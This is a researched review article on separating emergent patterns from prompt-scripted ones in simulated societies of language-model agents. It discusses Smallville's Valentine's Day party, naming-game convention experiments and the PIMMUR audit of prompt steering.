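# Telling emergent behavior from scripted roles in simulated societies of language model agents

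## What language model agent societies are, and what can produce a pattern in them

A language model agent society is a set of software agents, each driven by a large language model, that act repeatedly and can affect one another through messages, choices or a shared environment. Researchers build these societies to study how groups settle on conventions, cooperate, split into camps or set up institutions. The societies range from a handful of agents to a million, which the social media simulator OASIS can support, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

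Simulated societies are older than language models. In classic agent-based simulations, agents followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract signals. Language model agents communicate in ordinary sentences and start with a great deal of knowledge about how people behave. That knowledge makes their results hard to interpret. When a group of these agents does something recognizably social, the pattern may come from their interactions, from instructions in the prompts, or from the model's training text.

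### How an agent society runs

A language model takes in text, returns text, and retains nothing between calls. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, the software around the model that handles memory, tools, turn order, and the rules for what each agent sees. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness, and define an agentic model as the model plus its harness. At each turn, the scaffold assembles a prompt for one agent, sends it to the model, converts the reply into an action or a message, records the result, and moves on to the next agent. The prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as the rules of the world and the required form of the answer. The rest of the prompt contains the persona (a description of the agent's character, background or role), some of the agent's memories, and what the agent can currently perceive.

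*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, Smallville, a town modeled on the video game The Sims and inhabited by 25 agents. The simulation ran on gpt-3.5-turbo for two days of game time. Each agent's persona was a single paragraph. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The scaffold split each paragraph at its semicolons and stored the pieces as the agent's first memories.

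At every time step the model produced a sentence saying what the agent was doing. The game server turned that sentence into movement on the map, then added to the agent's memory everything within its visual range. Memories soon outgrew the prompt, so the scaffold had to choose among them. It gave each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The scaffold scored each memory on recency, importance and relevance, with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last used. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave when the memory was formed. Relevance measured how close the memory's text was in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the scaffold also asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent events, and stored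 those as memories too. It also had the model plan the day, first in rough outline and then in finer pieces, down to 5 to 15 minutes each, and stored the plans as memories.

Agents influenced one another mainly by talking. When one agent came within sight of another, the scaffold asked the model whether to react. If the answer was a conversation, the model wrote an opening line from the first agent's memories, and that line went into the second agent's prompt alongside the second agent's own memories. Both kept a record afterwards. So one agent's output became part of another's input, sometimes a day later and in a conversation with somebody else. (Verbs like "invite" and "decide" are shorthand for this process, as Park and colleagues say of their own account.)

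### The Valentine's Day party

At the start of the simulation, one agent, Isabella Rodriguez of Hobbs Cafe, had in memory an intent to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14. No other agent had the party in memory. Over the two days, Isabella invited friends and customers and decorated the cafe with help from Maria, a regular. Maria then asked Klaus to come with her.

When Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents at the end, 13 knew about the party, including Isabella. For each agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in its memory where it had heard the news. Five of the twelve invited agents attended. Of the seven that didn't, three cited other commitments, including a painter who was preparing a show. The other four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go. The number of agents who knew about one agent's candidacy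 for mayor also rose, from one to eight. Of the 300 possible pairs of agents, the number who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222.

In their abstract, the researchers write of "only a single user-specified notion", the party, but the body of the paper names a second, Maria's crush on Klaus, which was already in her persona. The lifelike moment when Maria shyly asks Klaus to the party therefore depends partly on a line that a person wrote. The researchers also set the party's date, time and place, but not who would hear about it, who would tell them, who would help, or who would come.

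Later descriptions tend to omit what the researchers programmed. In *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Joon Sung Park says, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." That is fair, since no rule governed the town as a whole. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the party among behaviors that are "not pre-programmed". That is too generous, because the party was the one thing the researchers did program.

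The paper does contain ablations, tests that remove one component and measure what changes, but they measured believability. One hundred human evaluators ranked how believable the agents' interview answers were with and without access to memories, plans and reflections. All the agents had already lived through the same two days with the full scaffold. The researchers chose this design because the simulations would have diverged if they had re-run the town for each version. The rankings therefore cannot show which component the party needed, and a fully scripted party might have looked just as believable.

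### Where a pattern can come from

A collective pattern in an agent society has six possible sources.

| Source | What it is | In the 2023 party |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A sentence in the prompt that tells agents to do what the study later reports | No reported prompt told guests to attend |
| Persona or seeded event | Character, history or happenings that the researchers supply | The plan for a party; Maria's crush |
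| Scaffold and environment | Memory, turn order, who can see and talk to whom | Agents converse when they meet, and many pass through the cafe |
| Model prior | What the model tends to answer before any interaction | A habit of agreeing to things |
| Recall of published results | Reproducing a finding that was in the training data | Implausible in 2023, possible in re-runs since |
| Interaction | One agent's output changing what another does | Twelve agents heard of the party in conversation |

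An instruction artifact is a pattern that researchers report as emergent but that appears because the prompt told agents to behave that way. Critics have since audited published studies for such artifacts. Personas can produce them less visibly. The simulation in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) had ten agents, three "norm entrepreneurs" and seven ordinary agents. The description of one ordinary agent, who shares the name Isabella Rodriguez with an agent in Smallville, includes the sentence "She always stops the customers in the Cafe from smoking and making noise." If smoking then dies out in that cafe, at least part of the norm was in her persona from the start. The Smallville Isabella's persona is less explicit. LLM Agent Tutorial's teaching page on the system, *Generative Agents*, gives her traits as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". The sample prompt that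 Park and colleagues print for Eddy Lin, a music student, has the same three adjectives.

Scaffolds can produce patterns that are easy to mistake for social behavior. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, rebuilt the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that malformed replies often triggered hard-coded fallback actions, such as a visit to the park. A researcher who saw only the map might have reported that the park had become a popular meeting place. Choi, Lee and colleagues also found that the original yes-or-no question about starting a conversation was overly sensitive to small changes in wording, so they replaced it with a score from 0 to 10, which the software converts into a probability.

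The model prior appeared in 2023 as excessive agreeableness, which Park and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests politely. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to the party. She rarely refused, and later said she was interested in English literature. This was cultural influence in a sense, but it depended on both a conversation and a model disposed to agree.

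Recall from training data is harder to detect. One Smallville agent described a neighbor named Adam Smith as the man who "authored Wealth of Nations", so a name alone was enough to bring in text from outside the simulation. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval", because a norm that agents converge on may already have been in the model's training data. Recall could now explain Isabella's party too. A 2025 model may well have been trained on the 2023 paper or on one of the many accounts of the party, and the re-run kept the names, the cafe and the date.

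It helps when researchers record which events they supplied to the agents. In *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026), one supplied event has an agent, Leo, criticizing "repeated voices" at a bar counter while another, Caleb, defends structure. The analysis separates such events from the replies that agents address to one another, so Emily's later question to Leo about the accusation counts as a response, but the quarrel itself doesn't.

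### Several sources at once

The re-run by Choi and colleagues gives a way to separate the possible causes of the party's turnout. They ran three pairs of simulations. In each pair, agents in one simulation read a news article about a swine flu epidemic the night before the party, and agents in the other read nothing. Attendance was 8, 6 and 8 agents without the article, and 1, 2 and 1 with it.

In two of the three flu runs Isabella postponed the party, so the low attendance there is due in large part to one agent's change of plan. The remaining pair of runs allows a cleaner comparison, since thirteen agents knew about the party in both, but eight came in the run without the flu and only one came in the flu run. The spread of the news therefore doesn't explain the difference. Agents hear about the party through conversation, but whether they then go depends on their personas, their plans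 for the day, the model's tendencies and, here, the article.

The flu condition also differed from the control in more than the article. Its planning prompt added that "a few neighbors had seemed unwell lately" and asked the model to explain how the news might affect the character's social interactions, while the control prompt did neither. In one run with an article about type 2 diabetes, seven guests still attended the party, so medical bad news is not enough to keep agents at home. Another ablation would be needed to measure how much of the drop in attendance came from the flu article and how much from the wording around it.

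The same five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came in all three runs without the flu. If guests were drawn at random from the 24 agents other than Isabella, lists of eight, six and eight names would have fewer than one name in common on average. Agents spread the invitations by talking, but something fixed before anyone spoke, whether persona, starting acquaintances or daily routine, strongly influenced who acted on them.

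Seeding the intent to hold a party also does not guarantee that the party happens. In a trial described in *AgentDynEx* (2025), on a different platform, three agents were supposed to plan a surprise party for a fourth. The most common failure, with a count of five in six, was "Agents plan endlessly, party never happens". The scaffold, cast and task all differ from Smallville's, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but the intent to hold a party is clearly not enough on its own.

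The party needed both Isabella's intent and conversation between agents. Without her intent there would presumably have been nothing to attend, and without conversation nobody else would have known about it, so it makes no sense to divide the credit between them by percentage. Instead of asking whether the whole party was emergent or scripted, it is better to ask which components the pattern requires, and how much its size changes when one of the others is altered.

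### A working definition of emergence

Emergence here means a population-level pattern that depends on interaction among the agents and that nobody wrote into what any agent was given. If every agent in a town separately prefers the cafe to the bar, the pattern is not emergent, because it would persist even if the agents never met. Obedience to a tax law in the system prompt is not emergent either, however much the agents interact, because the researcher wrote the law.

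By this definition, the spread of the news and the particular gathering of five emerged, but the party as an event did not, because it was in Isabella's memory from the start. The definition is easy to meet, since any rumor would qualify. It also includes cases where the model is recalling a published result but the agents have to interact before it does so, so recall needs separate tests.

There are competing definitions of emergence. One treats it as synergy, meaning information that the group carries jointly and no member carries alone. Another, the philosopher Mark Bedau's weak emergence, covers any system-level state that follows from the parts and their interactions but can be derived only by simulating them. Nearly every agent society would meet Bedau's definition, including scripted ones, because nobody can work out a language model's replies without running it.

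### Claims about AI systems and claims about people

The same simulation can support two different conclusions. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) contrasts computational social science, which uses groups of language models to explain existing social phenomena, with artificial life, which asks what can arise from simple interactions alone. Related work studies the agents themselves. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) treats norms among agents as an alignment question, because once companies deploy agents in populations, what matters is whether the population keeps behaving well as its members and connections change.

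For a claim about AI systems, the model prior is part of what is being studied. If deployed agents drift into agreement because training made them agreeable, that is a true and possibly important fact about them. Even a scripted pattern can matter, provided the deployed agents will have the same script, though it would still be wrong to call the pattern emergent. A claim about AI systems needs evidence that the pattern holds across models, wordings and repeated runs, in conditions like those of actual use. Najarro and colleagues similarly require that a result survive changes to incidental implementation details before anyone treats it as more than an artifact.

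A claim about people needs all that and a comparison with people as well. Choi and colleagues wanted to test the behavioral immune system, the hypothesis that humans avoid company when they sense a risk of infection. Their agents did avoid company, and they averaged 6.26 on a seven-point scale of disease avoidance with the flu news and 3.48 without it. But the hypothesis and many human experiments supporting it were published long before the model was trained, and the news article was adapted from a 2011 study. The agents' behavior may reflect how people act, or only what the model learned from writing about them. Choi and colleagues caution that current models draw chiefly on text from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations, and do not fully capture how humans respond to changes in survey wording. Van Duijn and colleagues would use simulations of this kind to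 generate hypotheses and pre-test interventions before field experiments. The empty cafe seems to offer a reasonable guess about human behavior and fairly good evidence about GPT-4.1-mini in one particular scaffold.

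## The view that shared conventions emerge from interaction alone

The Valentine's Day party involved too many factors for anyone to isolate the effect of interaction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) removed most of these factors in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Their agents have no personas, town or conversations. An agent only picks a name from a list and then learns whether another agent picked the same one. Groups of these agents still settle on one shared name. The researchers argue that the agreement comes from the interactions, since nobody asked for it and no agent could see the group. This is probably the cleanest example that defenders of emergence have.

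The experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population can come to share a word when nobody is in charge.

### One round of the game

A standard run has 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten possible names, each a single letter. A round goes like this:

1. The scaffold picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its own last five rounds: its choice, its partner's choice and the points. In an agent's first round the record is empty.
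3. Each agent returns one letter without seeing the other's.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The scaffold adds the result to both agents' records.

The supplement to the 2024 preprint by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli contains the full prompt. It describes a Player 1 in "a multi-round partnership game with Player 2 for 100 rounds" and has the model choose Player 1's letter. The prompt contains no reference to a population and, if anything, misleads the model by implying one steady partner, while the scaffold draws a partner at random each time and records all of them as Player 2. The prompt instructs the players to maximize their own points and describes examining the history as important, but it includes no suggested strategy or reward for agreement across the group.

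Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had already run a similar game with people, who had to name a pictured face. They earned 50 cents for a match and lost 25 cents for a mismatch.

### Agreement on one name

Ashery and colleagues ran the game with Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and populations of all four models converged. Early on, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the rest and eventually dominated. With three of the models, the group had a shared name by population round 15, when each agent had had about 30 turns (a population round has as many pairings as there are agents). Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. With Llama 3, the result also held for 200 agents and for a pool of all 26 letters.

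The 26-letter version is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents with empty memories already overwhelmingly chose A, the letter the populations then converged on. Much of that agreement would have existed even if the agents had never interacted. The ten-letter pool left A out, and Claude and Llama-2 showed no significant preference among its letters on the first move, so a shared favorite doesn't explain their agreement.

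Other researchers have since seen the same convergence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the models that reached consensus did so between two and twenty-eight times faster than the simple rule-following agents in the classical naming game, which needed a median of 2,076 interactions.

### A bias that the first move doesn't show

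Some letters won far more often than others over many runs, although each should win about equally often if all the names are equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and first tested the agents individually. They collected 5,000 or 10,000 first choices from each model with an empty memory, and could not reject an even split for any of the four models. Then they ran 40 populations per model. M won all 40 runs with both Llama 3 models, 36 with Llama-2 and 26 with Claude. They use the term "collective bias" for a group preference that the agents did not show when tested alone.

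In the most striking case, Llama-3-70B, agents picked M slightly less than half the time (48.7%) on the first move, yet M won every run. Claude's result is weaker than the paper suggests. A fair coin gives a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so by the researchers' 5% threshold Claude shows no clear collective bias. Llama-3-70B also shows no clear collective bias with another pair of letters, F and J, where its populations settled on F in 24 of 40 runs.

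The bias comes from how the models respond to their memories. Ashery and colleagues recorded what a Llama-3.1 agent does in its first three rounds. After one success, it repeated the winning letter 99.4% of the time, and after one failure, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Neither letter has a significant advantage overall at that stage, but M has one by the third round. The table pairs each likely history in which the partner's latest letter was M with its mirror image, in which M and Q are swapped.

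| The agent's first two rounds | Chance of picking M after seeing M last | Chance of picking Q after seeing Q last |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then failure | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Failure, then success | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Success, then failure | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Success, then success | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The number for M is higher in every row, and the gap is very large after two failures. If the model treated the letters alike, both columns would have the same numbers. Averaged over all eight histories, the agent picks M 56% of the time.

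Biased consensus also appeared with two other prompt wordings and with random strings as names, and a similar bias appeared in a version of Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning. Shuffling the list each time should rule out a preference for whichever letter comes first as the cause.

### How a small lead grows

A tilt of a few percentage points can decide the outcome because agents copy what is already common. Suppose each agent remembers the letters that five random partners used and picks the majority letter. If a share *p* of all choices are M, the chance that M has the majority among five remembered letters is

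next share = p³(10 − 15p + 6p²)

If M starts with a 51% share, its share rises to 52%, then 54%, 57%, 62%, 72%, 86% and 98%. The lead grows because the agents follow the majority. If they instead copied one of the five remembered letters at random, the expected share would stay at 51% however long they played.

This arithmetic ignores chance, which matters a great deal in a small group. Among 24 first choices, the share of M typically differs from its average by about ten percentage points, far more than the one-point effect of the preference. A preference that acted only on the first move would therefore lead to M winning barely more than half of the runs. M could win 40 out of 40 only with an advantage that recurs round after round, like the one in the table.

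Language models do seem to follow majorities in this way. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), a study of naming games that mix different models, finds that models assert the majority of their memory, and that larger models do so more strongly. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the tendency in a different setting. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others, asked which of two opinions it supported, and repeated this with one random agent at a time. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the answers:

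P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that the agent supports the first opinion, m is that opinion's lead in the group (from −1 to 1), β is the strength of majority-following, and h is the model's own lean. When β is large and h is small, the starting majority can determine the outcome even against the model's lean. Populations of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to the first. When they started with a large majority for the second, virtually all of them stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, populations ended at the opinion the model favored, whatever the starting split. These agents see the whole group and have no memory or payoffs, so the formula can't be applied directly to the naming game, but the results do show that a model's own preference determines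 the outcome in some cases and not in others.

### Committed minorities

In their third experiment, Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that would switch the whole population to the other letter.

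| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The letter that tends to win from a fresh start is also harder to displace, except with Claude, which had no clear favorite. Llama-3.1 populations switched from Q to M even without committed agents. Sixteen of 24 agents is a majority, as the researchers acknowledge. The results come from ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama-3-70B. That model also had a larger population and a shorter memory than the others, so its row isn't strictly comparable.

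*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the same three researchers, describes these reversals as matching predictions from human experiments and theoretical models. The threshold is 25% in human experiments and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models, so the agents' thresholds, which range from zero to 67%, are a loose match at best. The reversals do establish that a convention in these populations persists only while the agents' experience keeps supporting it, since agents that had settled on a letter for good would have ignored the newcomers.

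### What the researchers mean by emergence

Flint Ashery and colleagues call a pattern emergent when "purely local interactions" produce coordinated behavior across a population without "any centralized institution". The incentives must also be local, meaning that each agent tries to match its current partner and agreement across the group is an unintended consequence.

This is close to the working definition, which also requires the pattern to depend on interaction. The case of the letter A meets only the first definition, since the incentives were local and no institution intervened, but the agents would have agreed on A without playing. The ten-letter and two-letter results satisfy both definitions. The prompt tells agents to value a match, so the goal of coordinating with a partner is scripted, but the group-wide agreement is not.

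The researchers chose the naming game deliberately. Every letter in it has the same payoff, so neither the payoffs nor the published research gives an agent a reason to choose M. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the payoffs favor one action. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, a model can imitate a famous human result. When the researchers tried that game informally in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The choice of game is a good defense of the result about *which* name wins, but a weaker defense of the result that some name wins, because an agent could have learned that such games usually end in agreement without having learned which name wins.

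### Does the memory rule make consensus trivial?

In the classical naming game, as *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017) describes it, each agent keeps an inventory of words. A speaker utters one of its words at random. If the hearer doesn't have the word, it adds it. If the hearer does have it, both agents delete every other word they hold. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the code behind the Ashery experiment contains this deletion rule, known as inventory pruning. After a match both agents have only the matched word left, which makes further matches on it more likely by construction. That the model then picks the word is, they write, "trivial". (Their larger objection is that the models may be repeating results they have read.)

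The file they point to, NG_module.py, may be the wrong one. According to the README in cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, a copy of the original code, that file generates data for the theoretical model, whose rule-following agents Ashery and colleagues plotted for comparison. It is unclear from the README whether the language model runs also use the file. But the published prompt includes all the names and the model's last five rounds, failures included, and a pruned agent would have neither. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a 2025 follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, gives the memory rule in full. The rule only drops the oldest round, and the populations in that study nearly always converged.

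Oddly, the reply to Barrie and Törnberg doesn't make this point. It says that the update rule is an integral part of the naming game and "is implemented accordingly", which reads like a concession. It argues instead that agreement within pairs can hinder agreement across the group. In a population of 24, different pairs will have their first success with different names, and if every agent then kept its name for good, the population would stay divided.

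The opposite habit also fails to produce consensus. Suppose that agents always repeat a name after a match and always take their partner's name after a mismatch, which is very nearly what Llama-3.1 does in its second round. When an agent using Q meets an agent using M, they swap names, so the number of agents using each name never changes and the group never agrees. Consensus must therefore depend on how agents weigh a longer run of experience, which the prompt does not specify.

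Experiments with people also support the reply. Centola and Baronchelli put people into three kinds of network, with the same payoffs and information in each. All the groups in which everyone could meet everyone reached full agreement, including one of 96 people. When each person had only four possible partners, neighbors quickly agreed on a local name and kept using it. Success rates in those groups never rose above 75%, and no name became dominant within about 30 rounds.

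Still, the critics are right that consensus in the classical model depends heavily on pruning. In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues studied a variant in which agents prune after a match only with probability β (unrelated to the β of De Marzo and colleagues). The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains that β equals 1 in the classical game. If β is low enough, consensus gives way to lasting polarization or fragmentation.

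The objection is sound about the classical model but, on the available evidence, mistaken about the language model runs. The reply shows that local agreement doesn't automatically produce global agreement, but it doesn't establish where the agents' habits come from. A model that repeats a winning letter 99.4% of the time has something like a pruning rule of its own, which it could have acquired from the payoffs in the prompt or from its training.

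### Larger groups and networks

The 2025 study by Flint and colleagues also implies that a group's collective bias can be predicted from a single agent, provided that someone tests the agent with every possible memory and knows how the agents will meet. Testing it only with an empty memory misses the bias. With two names and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities in every state and used them to simulate large populations, after checking that the results closely matched runs with live models.

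Interaction is still necessary, because it determines which memories agents form and how often. Individual Llama agents prefer "straight" to "gay" as a name, but groups of six or more prefer "gay". Agents from all four models in the study start with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet populations of Qwen and Phi settle on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his".

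Above a certain size, which ranges from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every population that converges does so on the same word. This weakens one argument in the reply, which cites as evidence of emergence that populations do not always converge on the same convention. The outcome still depends on interaction, but the words have less equal chances of being adopted than the phrase "spontaneous emergence" suggests.

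Two studies extend this work. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) find that the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on which alternative they promote, and that a group can sometimes reach an otherwise unattainable convention by way of a third. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) place the stored choice probabilities on networks where each agent meets only its neighbors. Consensus takes up to twelve times longer on the sparsest networks. On the most uneven network, committed agents must make up 3% of the population to overturn a typical convention if they occupy the best-connected positions, and 16% if their positions are random.

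The network study also provides the most direct evidence for the interaction view, because the agents stay the same from one network to the next. In populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" wins every run when any two agents can meet, but "he" wins every run when each agent has four fixed neighbors. Passaro and colleagues found only two such reversals, both with GPT-4o, among the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. In the other 40, the same word won most runs on every network, so the way a model responds to its memories usually decides the winner, regardless of the network.

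## The view that many reported patterns are instructions carried out

The naming game's prompt gives an agent a reason to match its partner but does not mention agreement across the group. Prompts in other studies often ask more directly for the behavior being studied. In a 2024 simulation of fake news, for example, the researchers told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs, and then measured how belief in the news spread. If a prompt orders a behavior, a study of that behavior may only measure how well the model follows instructions. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such prompts are common enough to cast doubt on much of the field.

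They support this with an audit of 576 simulation studies, which gives a rough idea of how common steering is, and with re-runs of five published experiments. The re-runs are better evidence because they show what happens when the instruction is removed.

### What counts as steering

PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria that, in the view of Zhou and colleagues, a simulation should meet before anyone treats its results as evidence about human groups:

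- Profile: agents differ in background, personality, values or role.
- Interaction: one agent's output reaches another agent and can change what it does. A summary written by the researcher, such as "ten others chose A", does not qualify.
- Memory: agents keep something from earlier rounds.
- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't push agents toward the result.
- Unawareness: models can't work out from the prompt which experiment they are in.
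- Realism: the researchers compare their results with data about people, and not only with a theoretical model.

The minimal control criterion addresses instruction artifacts by requiring researchers to give agents only the essential facts about their environment and the actions open to them. Zhou and colleagues distinguish procedural instructions, such as the output format or a request to talk to neighbors, from directives about how to behave, such as an order to be skeptical. A directive violates minimal control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. Personas are generally acceptable unless researchers skew them toward the result, for instance by making most agents highly aggressive in a study of ordinary people.

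A study can fail the five criteria other than minimal control without scripting anything. In a pilot review of 39 papers, Zhou and colleagues passed the naming game on minimal control but failed it on profile, unawareness and realism. They failed *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* on minimal control, which seems right because one agent's description has her stopping customers from smoking. Smallville met all six criteria even though Isabella's party was in her memory from the start, so minimal control evidently doesn't cover seeded events.

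### The audit

For the full audit, Zhou and colleagues searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026. They used a majority vote of three language models to narrow 2,575 candidates to 350 papers, which contain 576 studies. To assess minimal control, they used six models to check whether anything in each study's prompts could steer agents toward the study's stated goal.

Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and only 2.4% met all six. The rest presumably lacked the information for a full verdict. A study can fail simply by giving every agent the same profile, so failure doesn't necessarily mean that the behavior was scripted. The six judges found steering in an average of 50.6% of the instructions, which is more relevant to the question of scripting.

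| Type of study | Flagged by GPT-5.6 | Flagged by Gemini-3.7 | Average of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd movement | 50% | 0% | 29% |
| Cooperation and trust | 63% | 25% | 41% |
| Norms, institutions and culture | 85% | 30% | 49% |
| Polarization and echo chambers | 82% | 29% | 53% |
| Persuasion and debate | 94% | 18% | 75% |
| Hidden-role games | 100% | 53% | 79% |
| Zero-sum games | 100% | 100% | 100% |
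| All studies | 72% | 27% | 50.6% |

The judges disagree a great deal. GPT-5.6 found steering in nearly three times as many prompts as Gemini-3.7 did, so the average depends heavily on which models Zhou and colleagues used. They counted an individual study as a failure if at least three of the six judges flagged it, so a tie was enough.

To check the model judges, two people coded 33 simulations from 20 randomly chosen papers. Agreement between the models and the people averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both sides flagged about half of the prompts, a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on roughly three in four. Kappa ranged from 0.24 for Gemini-3.7 to 0.61 for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8. The two people had co-written the paper and drafted the criteria, so the check doesn't show whether outside researchers would code the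 prompts the same way.

Many of the disagreements were about personality. The models often flagged ordinary traits, such as psychology's Big Five, as steering, even though their instructions allowed persona settings. This probably inflates the 50.6%.

The last rows of the table suggest another source of inflation. All six judges flagged every zero-sum game they could assess, including poker and tic-tac-toe. A poker player has to know that the aim is to win, and it would be odd to call that an artifact. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf are less clear-cut. If some players are told to hide who they are, a report that deception emerged is worthless, but a report on how well the other players detected it may be fine.

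Missing prompts could bias the figure in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues excluded studies that published neither prompts nor a link to code. Among the remaining studies, some links led to empty repositories and some papers printed only part of their prompts. The researchers left these gaps out of their calculations and suspect that studies with undisclosed prompts are less likely to comply.

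In the pilot review, human coders failed 20 of the 39 papers (51%) on minimal control, almost the same share as in the models' full audit, which offers some reassurance about the total. The pilot papers were a different and much smaller sample, and Zhou and colleagues used them to develop the criteria, so the match may be partly luck. Zhou and colleagues rate their confidence as moderate for the steering result and high for the other five criteria. "About half" seems a reasonable estimate of how often prompts contain something that looks like steering, but the verdicts aren't reliable enough to condemn any particular study.

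Reading a prompt also can't establish that a sentence in it produced the result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate test would be to remove the sentence and rerun the experiment, which isn't feasible for 576 studies. They did this for two of the five experiments they re-ran, the fake-news study and a telephone game. The other three re-runs, on social balance, herd behavior and network growth, mainly changed what agents could see or recognize.

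### Fake news without the order to be biased

The fake-news simulation has 30 agents, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, with random names, ages and personality traits. Two of them start out believing a false news item. In each of 20 rounds, every agent exchanges opinions with three others, summarizes what it has heard, updates its memory, and reports whether it believes the item.

The original prompt for that last step mentions that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and adds that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". It describes this tendency as being more inclined to believe information that fits existing beliefs and more skeptical of information that contradicts them. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation with this passage, without it, and with a reversed version that favors information contradicting the agent's beliefs. In each condition, they ran six news items three times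 each, for a total of 18 runs.

An average of 56% of agents believed the news at the end with the passage, compared with 33% without it. Zhou and colleagues describe the reported convergence of belief as having "largely collapsed", which is too strong for a fall of about two-fifths. Without any instruction to be biased, about ten of the 30 agents still believed the news, up from the two that the researchers seeded.

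The remaining belief might come from agents persuading one another, or from the model prior, if GPT-3.5 tends to treat some of the items as plausible without any persuasion. Zhou and colleagues report no condition in which agents judged the news without hearing from others, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. What GPT-3.5 learned in training clearly matters for some items. Without the passage, agents used basic geography to reject a false claim about hurricanes at the equator, and nearly all the runs with scientific misinformation reached universal disbelief within five rounds. Belief in the other items must therefore have averaged more than 33%.

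The reported statistics are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues give t(17) = 4.35 and P = 0.011 for the difference between 56% and 33%, where P is the chance of a difference at least this large if the passage had no effect. But a t of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom gives a P value of about 0.0004. In their methods section, they describe a test for independent samples, which would have 34 degrees of freedom with 18 runs in each condition. If the spreads printed beside the two means are standard deviations, that test gives a t of about 2.68 and a P value of about 0.011. The researchers most likely mixed two tests, taking the P value from an independent test and the t value from a paired one, which matches up runs across the two conditions.

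The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level under either a paired or an independent test, but its size is less certain under the independent test. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from 11.5 to 35.1 percentage points, close to what a paired test would give. An independent test would give roughly 6 to 41 points.

To rule out the possibility that any change of wording would have had the same effect, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with rephrased prompts. The gap between the two conditions shrank to 16 points but did not disappear. (The statistics have the same problem here: t(17) = 4.48 implies a P value of about 0.0003, not the reported 0.009.)

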